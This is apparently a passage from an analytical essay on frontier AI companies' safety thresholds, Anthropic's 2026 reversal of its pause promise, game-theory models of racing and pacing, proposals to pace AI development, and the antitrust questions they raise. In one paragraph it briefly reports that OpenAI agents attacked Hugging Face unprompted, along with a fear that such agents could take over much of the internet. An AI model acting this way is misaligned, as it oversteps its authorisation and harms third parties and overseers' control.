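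These numbers measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company may protect its weights well but say little about how, because the details would help thieves. The zeros therefore do not prove that 11 companies had done nothing, only that outsiders had no public evidence for believing them. Even the high scores provide little evidence about thresholds, because none of the eight commitments required a company to stop developing a model.

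The study of twelve safety frameworks in the previous section scored companies' promises, and Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what the companies had done. Neither could test whether a developer would keep a costly promise that had not yet come due. Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

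### What breaking a promise cost

The most visible consequence for Anthropic was bad press. Mowshowitz writes that almost all mainstream coverage presented the change as a retreat from the company's core safety promises, and cites a Wall Street Journal headline about Anthropic dialling back its commitments. Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be going the same way as its rivals. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the plan to publish more about risks, but worried that without a clear line at which to stop, danger could rise gradually without any single moment that would alarm people.

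Anthropic also lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely, including some it had recruited or hoped to recruit. Mowshowitz argues that their anger was the only thing enforcing the promise. Karnofsky had complained that people's anger at revisions made it harder to improve the policy. If companies persuade the public that revising a safety promise is normal, they also weaken the penalty for breaking the next one.

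This penalty falls mainly on companies that make promises. One reader of Mowshowitz's post had lost faith in Anthropic but was still distressed that critics were punishing it more than OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously. A developer that watched the reaction might conclude that promising nothing was safer.

Two resignations followed in the autumn. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

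These departures were not simply penalties for broken promises. Coxon left seven months after Anthropic's reversal and criticised both companies. Robinson left OpenAI just after it had paused training and shelved a model. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers altogether. His appeal may put pressure on the industry, but it gives a company little reason to keep a particular promise, because it asks staff to leave either way.

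There is little sign that the reversal drove away customers or investors. Anthropic kept releasing leading models and filed to go public on 26 October 2026, eight months after dropping the promise. A smaller effect is still possible. When the German chancellor questioned Europe's emissions trading system, analysts could watch allowance prices fall within days, but Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in February 2026. Even a share price would have been hard to interpret, because investors might have welcomed the end of a promise that could have stopped the company from selling its best products.

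Anthropic suffered a clearer commercial penalty in 2026 for refusing to give up a restriction. It had asked the US government for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September and that Anthropic had asked for a rehearing. Mowshowitz, who thought little of the company's new commitments, credited it for taking that stand. He has more hope for a developer that takes a stand now than for one that promises to do so later.

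## How rivalry between developers affects a promise to pause

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it argued that a company that stops alone lets its least careful rivals set the pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that two companies that care only about profit could sometimes slow down together without being forced to. But under many of the same conditions, they might also race, even though both would be better off slowing down.

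### A race with a shared disaster

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total progress so far. The safety level, the capability that the world can handle safely, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk until one firm's capability exceeds the safety level. Both firms then face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the safety level, so a firm that holds back is in as much danger as its rival.

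Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂),

where A₁ is its own capability and A₂ is its rival's. The parameter α measures how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how quickly its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r, and development itself costs nothing.

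Suppose the firms start level with each other and exactly at the safety level. If both pace, which here means advancing at speed g, they stay at the safety level and avoid all risk. Their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β), so as a multiple of today's yearly profit, each firm is worth

P = 1/[r − g(α − β)].

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they rise above the safety level at once. In the simplest version of the game, the yearly risk then jumps to λ₀ and stays there however far they go. Each firm is worth

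R = 1/[r − (α − β) + λ₀].

With α − β = 0.10, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 and racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ₀), where λ₀ is the annual risk. Racing would be worth 20 without any risk, but its value falls to 10 when λ₀ is 0.05. Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing once the risk exceeds about 5% a year.

The risk must be high before the firms prefer to slow down, because they count a disaster only as lost profit. At a risk of 4% a year, racing is worth 11.1 and both firms prefer it, although the chance of disaster within ten years is about 33%. Most other people would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took the harm to society into account.

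### Why firms may race when both would rather pace

Suppose now that the risk is 10% a year, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. Joint pacing is worth 10 to each firm, and joint racing only 6.7. But if one firm slows to half speed while the other keeps racing, the slower firm is worth 3.3. Its profits shrink by 5% a year as its rival pulls ahead, and slowing down does not reduce the risk, because the rival alone determines how far the industry is above the safety level. A firm that expects its rival to race will therefore race too.

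If the firm instead expects its rival to pace until someone else races, speeding up would lead to joint racing, worth 6.7, so the firm prefers to keep pacing. Joint pacing and joint racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh show that joint pacing is an equilibrium whenever both firms prefer it to joint racing, provided that each can see at once what the other is doing. Their preference doesn't rule out racing, however. The outcome depends on two cutoffs for the risk:

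(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

When λ₀ is below the first cutoff (0.05 in the example), racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the second (0.15 in the example), pacing is an equilibrium but a plan to race in all circumstances is not. If the risk keeps growing as the firms move further above the safety level, an "effective hazard" replaces λ₀. This is the constant risk that would give racing the same value.

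| Yearly risk (λ₀) | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | 5 | Pacing only |

The second cutoff comes from the column for a leader that slows alone. A firm with a large lead can remove the risk by staying at the safety level, at least until its rival catches up, which a firm level with its rival cannot do. Slowing uses up part of the lead, so it is worth only 5. When the risk is 10%, racing is worth more than that, so the leader keeps racing if it expects its rival never to slow down. When the risk is 20%, racing is worth only 4, so the leader slows down even without a promise. With a smaller lead, slowing is worth between 5 and the value of racing, because the leader starts racing again once the rival has caught up.

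The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the range in which firms may race against their joint interest is wider when a rival's progress hurts them more. If α were 2 and β were 1.9, both firms would still prefer to pace at any risk above 5%, because the difference between α and β is the same. But racing would remain an equilibrium until λ₀ reached 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. A high β seems realistic because frontier developers sell similar products to many of the same customers.

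Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because racing then gives a firm less of an advantage over one that paces. At g = 0.8, with α and β back at 0.3 and 0.2, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06. Patience also makes pacing more attractive if the risk grows with distance, since a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages of the race.

The firms' starting positions also matter. If they are tied but already above the safety level, they can pause until safety catches up, but they bear the risk in the meantime. In the example with a risk of 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if it takes no more than about 3.2 years. If safety would take longer to catch up, both firms race even under the strategy that would otherwise lead them to pace. Developers that put off slowing down until the danger is obvious may therefore no longer have enough reason to do it.

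In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing consensus that AI progress might need to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does, so both need enforceable promises, as in Schelling's one-off game. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and respond, and between the two cutoffs they need only enough reassurance that the other will slow down. The prospect of the rival racing again then deters each firm from breaking its promise, even without a court or regulator.

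### Why secret progress makes pacing harder

A rival can respond only to what it sees, and AI companies have often built more capable models than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between a model's development and its release, when the rival first learns of it. During that lag, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L over a rival that is pacing. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it can never close the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

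With α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and a risk of 10% a year, pacing remains an equilibrium if the lag is less than about 5.8 years. At a risk of 6%, the limit falls to one year, and at 5% any lag is too long. If α is 2 and β is 1.9, so that a lead is worth much more, the limit is only about five months even at a risk of 10%. Nobody has estimated these parameters for real AI companies, but the last case shows that a lag of a few months could undermine a slowdown.

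When the lag is too long, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off pacing but neither can trust the other to do so. Pacing can survive a lag of any length only above the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

### What the model leaves out

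Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms, but at least four American companies and several Chinese ones compete at the frontier. With more firms, one that keeps racing is enough to take the industry above the safety level. Each firm needs to be confident about every other firm's plans, and it is harder to tell which one has broken an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they do not model rivalry between firms and rivalry between countries together.

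The model's other large simplification is that safety progresses at the same rate whatever the firms do. In practice, AI companies do much of the safety research, and they do it on their own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, g depends on how capable the models are and on how many people a company moves from building them to studying them. A slowdown could then be worth more than the model implies if companies use the time well, or less if slower growth leaves them with less money for safety research.

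The firms in the model know exactly where the safety level is, but real developers can't agree on it, and Anthropic found its own tests for biological dangers inconclusive. Two companies that sincerely want to stay at the safety level may therefore choose different speeds, and each may mistake the other's choice for cheating.

### Offers to slow down if others do

If developers are between the two cutoffs, a public offer to slow down could help even though nobody can enforce it, because it changes what rivals expect. For this to work, the company would have to state what it will do, under what conditions, and how rivals can check.

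In its Charter, OpenAI made an early promise about what it would do if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first: "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). However, OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor's values and caution were good enough.

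In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic stressed that AI could not yet develop its own successor unaided, but found the acceleration alarming and raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. This did not commit Anthropic to pausing, but by mentioning verification, the company acknowledged that rivals could not rely on each other's word alone.

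On 28 July, workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By September, Fudenberg and Koh counted 1,386 signatures. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the signatories included Amodei, as well as chief scientists and company co-founders.

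The signers acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, but they proposed a task for governments and did not offer to slow down themselves if others did. The AI Daily Brief reported the objection that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could, in theory, stop itself. The objection has some merit because some of the signers were senior enough to influence how fast their companies moved. Most were not, and a public statement may have been one of their few ways to show management and rivals how many colleagues would support a slowdown.

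In early September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had become convinced that development had to slow because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

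Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it would take whatever its rivals did. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he did not name a speed that Anthropic would accept if others accepted it too.

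Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, wrote only "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed publicly, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

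The exchange showed that the heads of four leading developers thought AI was moving too fast, which is some evidence that they would prefer what Fudenberg and Koh call joint pacing. But it gave them much less reason to expect each other to slow down. Two of the four companies promised to let evaluators in, and none of the reported replies included a speed, a date or a condition that would oblige the company to act. Anthropic's policy still contained the most specific conditional promise to delay.

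OpenAI put off one step that might have added to the pressure to race. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had been heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, but that OpenAI would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. OpenAI gave something up by waiting, or at least delayed a benefit, so the decision is a better signal of commitment than a message of support.

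### Checking on a rival

Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing. He compares them to the supervisors some regulators place alongside a bank's staff. By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators help because the rival learns sooner that a firm has sped up, so the evaluators would have to pass on what they see. Amodei's evaluators are supposed to check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training. But a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would need to know how capable the company's unreleased models are and how fast they are improving. That is the information a company most wants to keep from competitors. The evaluators could perhaps confirm that a company had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing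 by how much.

The developers would first need to agree on what to measure. For the international part of his plan, Amodei refers to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles on each side. Inspectors can count missiles, whereas Anthropic has had to rewrite its own definition of a doubling in AI progress several times. Developers could limit computing power instead, which is easier to measure, but a company could keep to that limit and still speed up by improving its algorithms, which automated AI researchers might do well.

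### Chinese developers

A slowdown limited to the United States would leave Chinese developers free to continue. According to Grech, Donald Trump cited this when he rejected Amodei's proposal, saying it would give China a competitive advantage. The model partly supports his worry. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader slows down while the follower races until it has caught up, and then both pace. An American government that wants to preserve its lead would not accept that, even if both countries ended up safer.

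Amodei tries to avoid this outcome by slowing the follower too. He wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it seeks safety agreements with China. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it defends its advantage in computing power. That may be true if China's leaders are more willing to negotiate from behind. But they may equally suspect that the United States wants an agreement to make its lead permanent, in which case they would have little reason to sign.

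ABC News reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. But if self-improvement makes progress accelerate, even a small difference in speed could soon produce a large lead, so each side would have a strong incentive to cheat.

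The first practical result was more modest. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline can stop one side from misreading an accident as an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. If they are right, Chinese competition is a stronger reason to limit how long American companies slow down than to keep them from slowing down at all.

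### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow its own development for any reason, but if several companies agree to do so, a court may see them as a cartel that gives customers a worse product. Felstead warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* described concern within AI companies that working with competitors on safety would attract regulators' attention, and noted that Anthropic had asked for guidance on what was allowed.

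On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. According to Huamani, they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through Amodei's essay of 12 September and the replies that day, and that subscribers would therefore get less for their money. They say the coordination began with the employees' statement in July.

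The plaintiffs object that the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not mind the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies could itself lead to disaster.

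The plaintiffs may find it hard to show that there was an agreement. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, and the replies contained few commitments. The lack of commitments weakens the antitrust case, but it also makes the exchange a weak promise. A company that tells its rivals exactly how far it will slow down if they do the same, and lets them check, gives them good reason to believe it, but also gives a court much better evidence of an illegal agreement. Even an unsuccessful suit may therefore encourage companies to keep their offers vague.

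It is also unclear whom a slowdown would benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that slow down earn less at first than firms that race, and gain only because they are more likely to avoid disaster. But the model leaves out the cost of development. Companies spend enormous sums on training, so an agreement to train less could raise their profits even if it did nothing for safety. A regulator would have trouble telling whether the companies had made such an agreement for safety or for profit.

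### The request for an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so they could coordinate a slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt by established companies to protect themselves from competition.

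The Federal Trade Commission is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, was also sceptical. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Trump went further, dismissing the idea behind Amodei's essay as a "sick conspiracy" and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

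David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, raised a simpler objection when he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Legally, he has a point, and Altman partly conceded it when he said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also show that a company can stop briefly without its rivals. But Sacks's objection depends on a company achieving something by slowing down when its rivals don't. In the example above, a firm level with its rival halves its value by slowing alone and leaves the risk unchanged. His objection is stronger against a company with a clear lead, which can reduce the risk by itself.

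Critics of the administration were wary of an exemption too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. If every company slows by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead and faces less danger of being overtaken. Amodei may be sincere, but his proposal also suits his company, so rivals and regulators can learn little about his motives from it alone.

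A narrower exemption might have answered some of these objections. It could have covered talks about safety standards and the sharing of test results, while leaving prices and products to competition. Excluding the pace of development would have been harder, because that is what the companies wanted to coordinate.

### What followed

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies met at the White House, where six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei later wrote that it also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. If the companies carry out these measures, they will be better able to check each other. But the accord was not an agreement to slow down. Basu (2026),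 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In November, Amodei wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but remained convinced that it had to slow down. He cited evaluators at Anthropic, the White House accord and the hotline with China as progress since September. He then discussed legislation and further steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily and alone. His original second step, an agreement between companies on the rate of progress, had become mainly a matter for Congress.

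Little evidence suggests that a joint slowdown followed. OpenAI ended its September pause without waiting for a commitment from anyone else, and in November both it and Anthropic released stronger models. Either company may have been moving more slowly than it could have, but a rival could not have learned that from the releases, so it had no added reason to slow down.

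## Where the carbon argument fits AI developers and where it does not

A carbon price changes what companies build only if they believe it will last, whereas a safety threshold can protect people even if nobody expects the developer to keep to it, as long as the developer does stop when the threshold is reached. Brunner and colleagues' argument about hold-up therefore needs adapting before it can apply to AI companies.

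Safety thresholds are more like the pledges countries make to limit their own emissions under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty.

| | Carbon price | National climate pledge | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | A government | A government | A company |
| What it promises | To charge others for emissions | To cut its own country's emissions | To restrain its own work |
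| Who should believe it | Investors | Other governments | Staff, regulators, the public and sometimes rivals |
| What they may do in response | Build clean plants | Cut their own emissions | Join the company, hold back new rules, adopt similar policies |
| What they cannot get back | Most of the cost of a plant | Money spent on early cuts | Years of work, missed chances to regulate |
| Who gains from a breach | Electricity users and polluters | The country's polluters and their customers | The company, its investors and its customers |

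### Who relies on the promise

Hold-up has only a weak counterpart in AI. A researcher who joins a company because of its safety promise gives up other jobs, and a legislature that holds back a law for the same reason may not get another chance soon. But the researcher can resign, whereas a wind farm's owner can't move it. The developer can also keep its promise without the researcher or the legislature.

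Credibility matters more when a promise is meant to influence rivals. Ismer and Neuhoff (2009) argue that a government's commitment to a carbon price must be credible to foreign governments as well as to investors. Rival AI developers are in much the same position as those foreign governments, and may hold back only if they expect others to do the same.

People who have relied on a carbon policy also have a reason to defend it. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviews 72 articles on long-term climate policy. In one of them, Delfgaauw and Swank argue that a green subsidy can last without any formal commitment if most citizens have invested in the technology. In 2023, for example, the Dutch parliament kept a subsidy for solar panels, even though panels had become cheaper, because many households had already bought them.

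A safety threshold has fewer natural defenders than a carbon policy. Customers whose products rely on a developer's models would lose from a pause and might press the company to break its promise. The public would benefit, but most people don't follow these policies and have no say in the company. Employees who joined because of the promise are the most like the Dutch households, but there are far fewer of them.

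### The comparison with national climate pledges

Weak enforcement and ambiguity are problems for both climate pledges and safety thresholds. The Paris Agreement has no strong means of enforcement, and many countries' long-term targets are ambiguous about their timing and legal status. Sprinz and Tørstad point out that ambiguity makes it hard to hold a government to account. It is also hard to hold a developer to account when it promises a "strong argument" for safety without saying what would count as one.

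They also report that governments' long-term promises are more credible when those governments have the capacity to keep them. A developer may likewise fail to keep a promise because it doesn't know how to build the safeguard, as Anthropic feared with protection against state-backed hackers.

The comparison is weaker for the consequences of a breach. A country that misses its target one year can partly make up for it later, because climate damage depends on emissions accumulated over decades. A developer may be unable to undo the harm from a single dangerous model. A company that pauses can also lose its place at the frontier, whereas a country with strict climate policies may lose some industries but will still exist.

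Climate researchers at first blamed governments' broken pledges mostly on free-riding, in which each country leaves the effort to others. More recently, they have emphasised conflict within countries between those who gain from clean energy and those who lose. A government facing strong opposition at home might drop its pledge even if every other country kept its own.

An AI company has internal conflicts too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A company that blames its rivals when it drops a promise may be right, but pressure from its own investors could lead to the same decision. One test is whether the company would have paused if its rivals had also paused.

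### Three reasons for dropping a threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally advanced developers reach a safety threshold and each considers a six-month pause. Both care about harm to the public and their own market position. If one pauses alone, it avoids expected harm of 30 but loses 40 in market position, which leaves it 10 worse off than if both had continued. If both pause, they avoid expected harm of 60 and each loses only 10 in market position, which leaves each 50 better off than if both had continued.

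To see whether a company would continue while its rival pauses, suppose that 10 of the 40 is lost to the delay itself and the other 30 goes to the rival. The company that continues then gains 30 in position, and it also benefits because the rival's pause avoids 30 in harm.

| Value to the company | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 50 | −10 |
| Company continues | 60 | 0 |

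The company is better off by 10 if it continues than if it pauses, whatever its rival does. This is a **collective action problem** because both companies would prefer a joint pause, but each has a reason to leave it. Only a penalty above 10 would sustain a lone pause, and such a penalty on both companies would also sustain a joint one. However, if leaving the joint pause gained a company less than 20 in position, it would keep pausing without a penalty as long as it expected its rival to pause too.

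A company may instead drop its threshold because of new evidence. Suppose better tests show that the model is much less dangerous than the developers feared, and that a joint pause would avoid harm of only 8. Since pausing would still cost each company 10, neither would want to pause even if the other was certain to join. A penalty would then do damage by forcing the companies to keep a promise that no longer served its purpose.

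**Time inconsistency** does not require new evidence. With the original numbers, suppose a company expects its rival to continue, so it would lose 10 by pausing. If people believe its promise to pause, it gains 15 from better recruits, public trust and lighter regulation. Making and keeping the promise is worth 15 − 10 = 5, so the promise looks worthwhile at the start. But when the pause is due, the company already has the 15. If it can keep that benefit after breaking the promise, it would only lose 10 by pausing, so it breaks the promise.

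If the company would lose more than 10 of that benefit by breaking its promise, for example because staff would leave and regulators would become stricter, it would pause. The lost benefit is then part of its cost of deviation. Rivalry and time inconsistency can also occur together, as in this example. The company would lose a lot by pausing because of its rivals, but it promised to pause anyway because of the early benefits.

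### Which reason fits the reversal of February 2026

Anthropic's explanation was that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. Anthropic still promises to delay if necessary when all its relevant competitors are careful, which is consistent with its main objection being to pausing alone.

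Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity to catch up. If the rival in the example cares only a sixth as much about the harm, a joint pause is worth 60/6 − 10 = 0 to it, so it gains nothing from an agreement. If Karnofsky is right about these companies, a promise to pause if they also pause will rarely take effect, and only outside pressure such as regulation could make them slow down.

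A lone pause might still be worthwhile if it persuaded others to act. GovAI argues that such a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted efforts to solve the collective action problem. In the example, a company should pause if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will immediately join. Karnofsky, who expected a lone pause to look like a false alarm, thinks it would also help rivals raise money and recruit staff. He adds that a company in the lead is often in the best position to propose a truce. Nobody has tested GovAI's prediction or Karnofsky's, because no leading developer has paused for months to warn the others.

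Competition was hardly new information, since Anthropic's 2023 policy had already ruled it out as an excuse except in an extreme emergency. Frontier developers nearly always have competitors, so an exception for ordinary competition would have removed most of the promise's force. But Anthropic might have underestimated how intense competition would become.

Karnofsky describes the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws. He says that neither a high risk from current models nor a sudden realisation about regulation prompted it. He had doubted from the start that companies could protect their models from state-backed thieves if very advanced AI arrived very soon, but he still thought it useful to agree on the goal and work out a solution later. He was not at Anthropic in 2023, so his doubts don't show what the company believed when it made the promise.

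Anthropic's published view changed quite late. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although Anthropic had not yet defined the strictest ones. Nine months later, the company warned that some safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year by then, so at least one senior person involved with the policy probably had doubts when Anthropic published Version 2.2.

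Anthropic has a better case for saying that politics changed. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help provide safeguards that one company could not manage alone. That hope was reasonable, and the fact that it was not met is a reason to reconsider the policy. But a company's promise to pause even if its rivals do not matters most when governments have failed to act. If governments had required all developers to pause, Anthropic's promise would have added little.

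Critics who say that Anthropic benefited from the promise and then abandoned it are describing time inconsistency. The company had attracted some staff partly through its policy, and it kept the work they had done after it withdrew the promise. But the withdrawal lost it some trust, and nobody has measured how many employees or officials had relied on the promise. There is therefore good evidence that the promise brought benefits, but weak evidence of how large they were and how much of them Anthropic kept.

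The timing suggests that Anthropic was not simply exploiting people's trust. It could have kept the promise until a pause fell due and then invoked its exception for careless rivals. GovAI warns that this would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the overall risk. Karnofsky thought a last-minute change would also have encouraged other developers to abandon their promises as soon as they became inconvenient. But good faith doesn't rule out time inconsistency, as the flood plain example showed.

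Anthropic most plausibly dropped its promise to pause because of both rivalry and time inconsistency. Rivalry meant that pausing would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but Anthropic could foresee this when it made the promise, and by 2026 it had already received some of the promise's benefits. The ambiguous test results are a weaker explanation.

### What an unenforced threshold can still change

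A promise that a company can withdraw may still affect how it works in the meantime. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's policy pushed staff to improve safeguards mainly because everyone knew the company had publicly declared a goal and its leaders supported it. Missing the goal would have embarrassed the company. After Anthropic published a report on its biological weapons safeguards in 2025, colleagues often told staff who wanted to weaken one that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

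The policy had more mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to concentrate on a few protections against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

Anthropic's next level of safeguards seemed so far out of reach that it created little urgency. Staff could attempt measures that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. The thresholds therefore encouraged preparation most when the safeguards were achievable, and least for the models Anthropic expected to be most dangerous. An overambitious carbon price can backfire in a similar way.

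Anthropic's example also influenced other companies. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and GovAI counts 11 companies in total that have followed it. Anthropic was not the only influence, since governments were asking for such frameworks too, notably at the Seoul summit. But its policy gave other companies a model to copy, whether or not Anthropic would keep its own promise.

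The frameworks also helped shape laws in California and New York and the EU's rules for AI. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so they are much more willing to require what developers already do. This helps explain why governments began to require published frameworks but, in his view, had not come close to requiring pauses. A company can show that publishing a framework is feasible without giving up much, but it can hardly show that a long pause is feasible without taking one.

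Employees can use a threshold to judge their employer. Even if they cannot stop a decision, they can object to it, report a breach or resign. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. This promise makes a breach more likely to become public, which gives the company more reason to keep to its threshold. But the company can still rewrite the threshold, and employees then have to object to the new policy instead of pointing to a breach of the old one.

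### Private evidence and self-judged triggers

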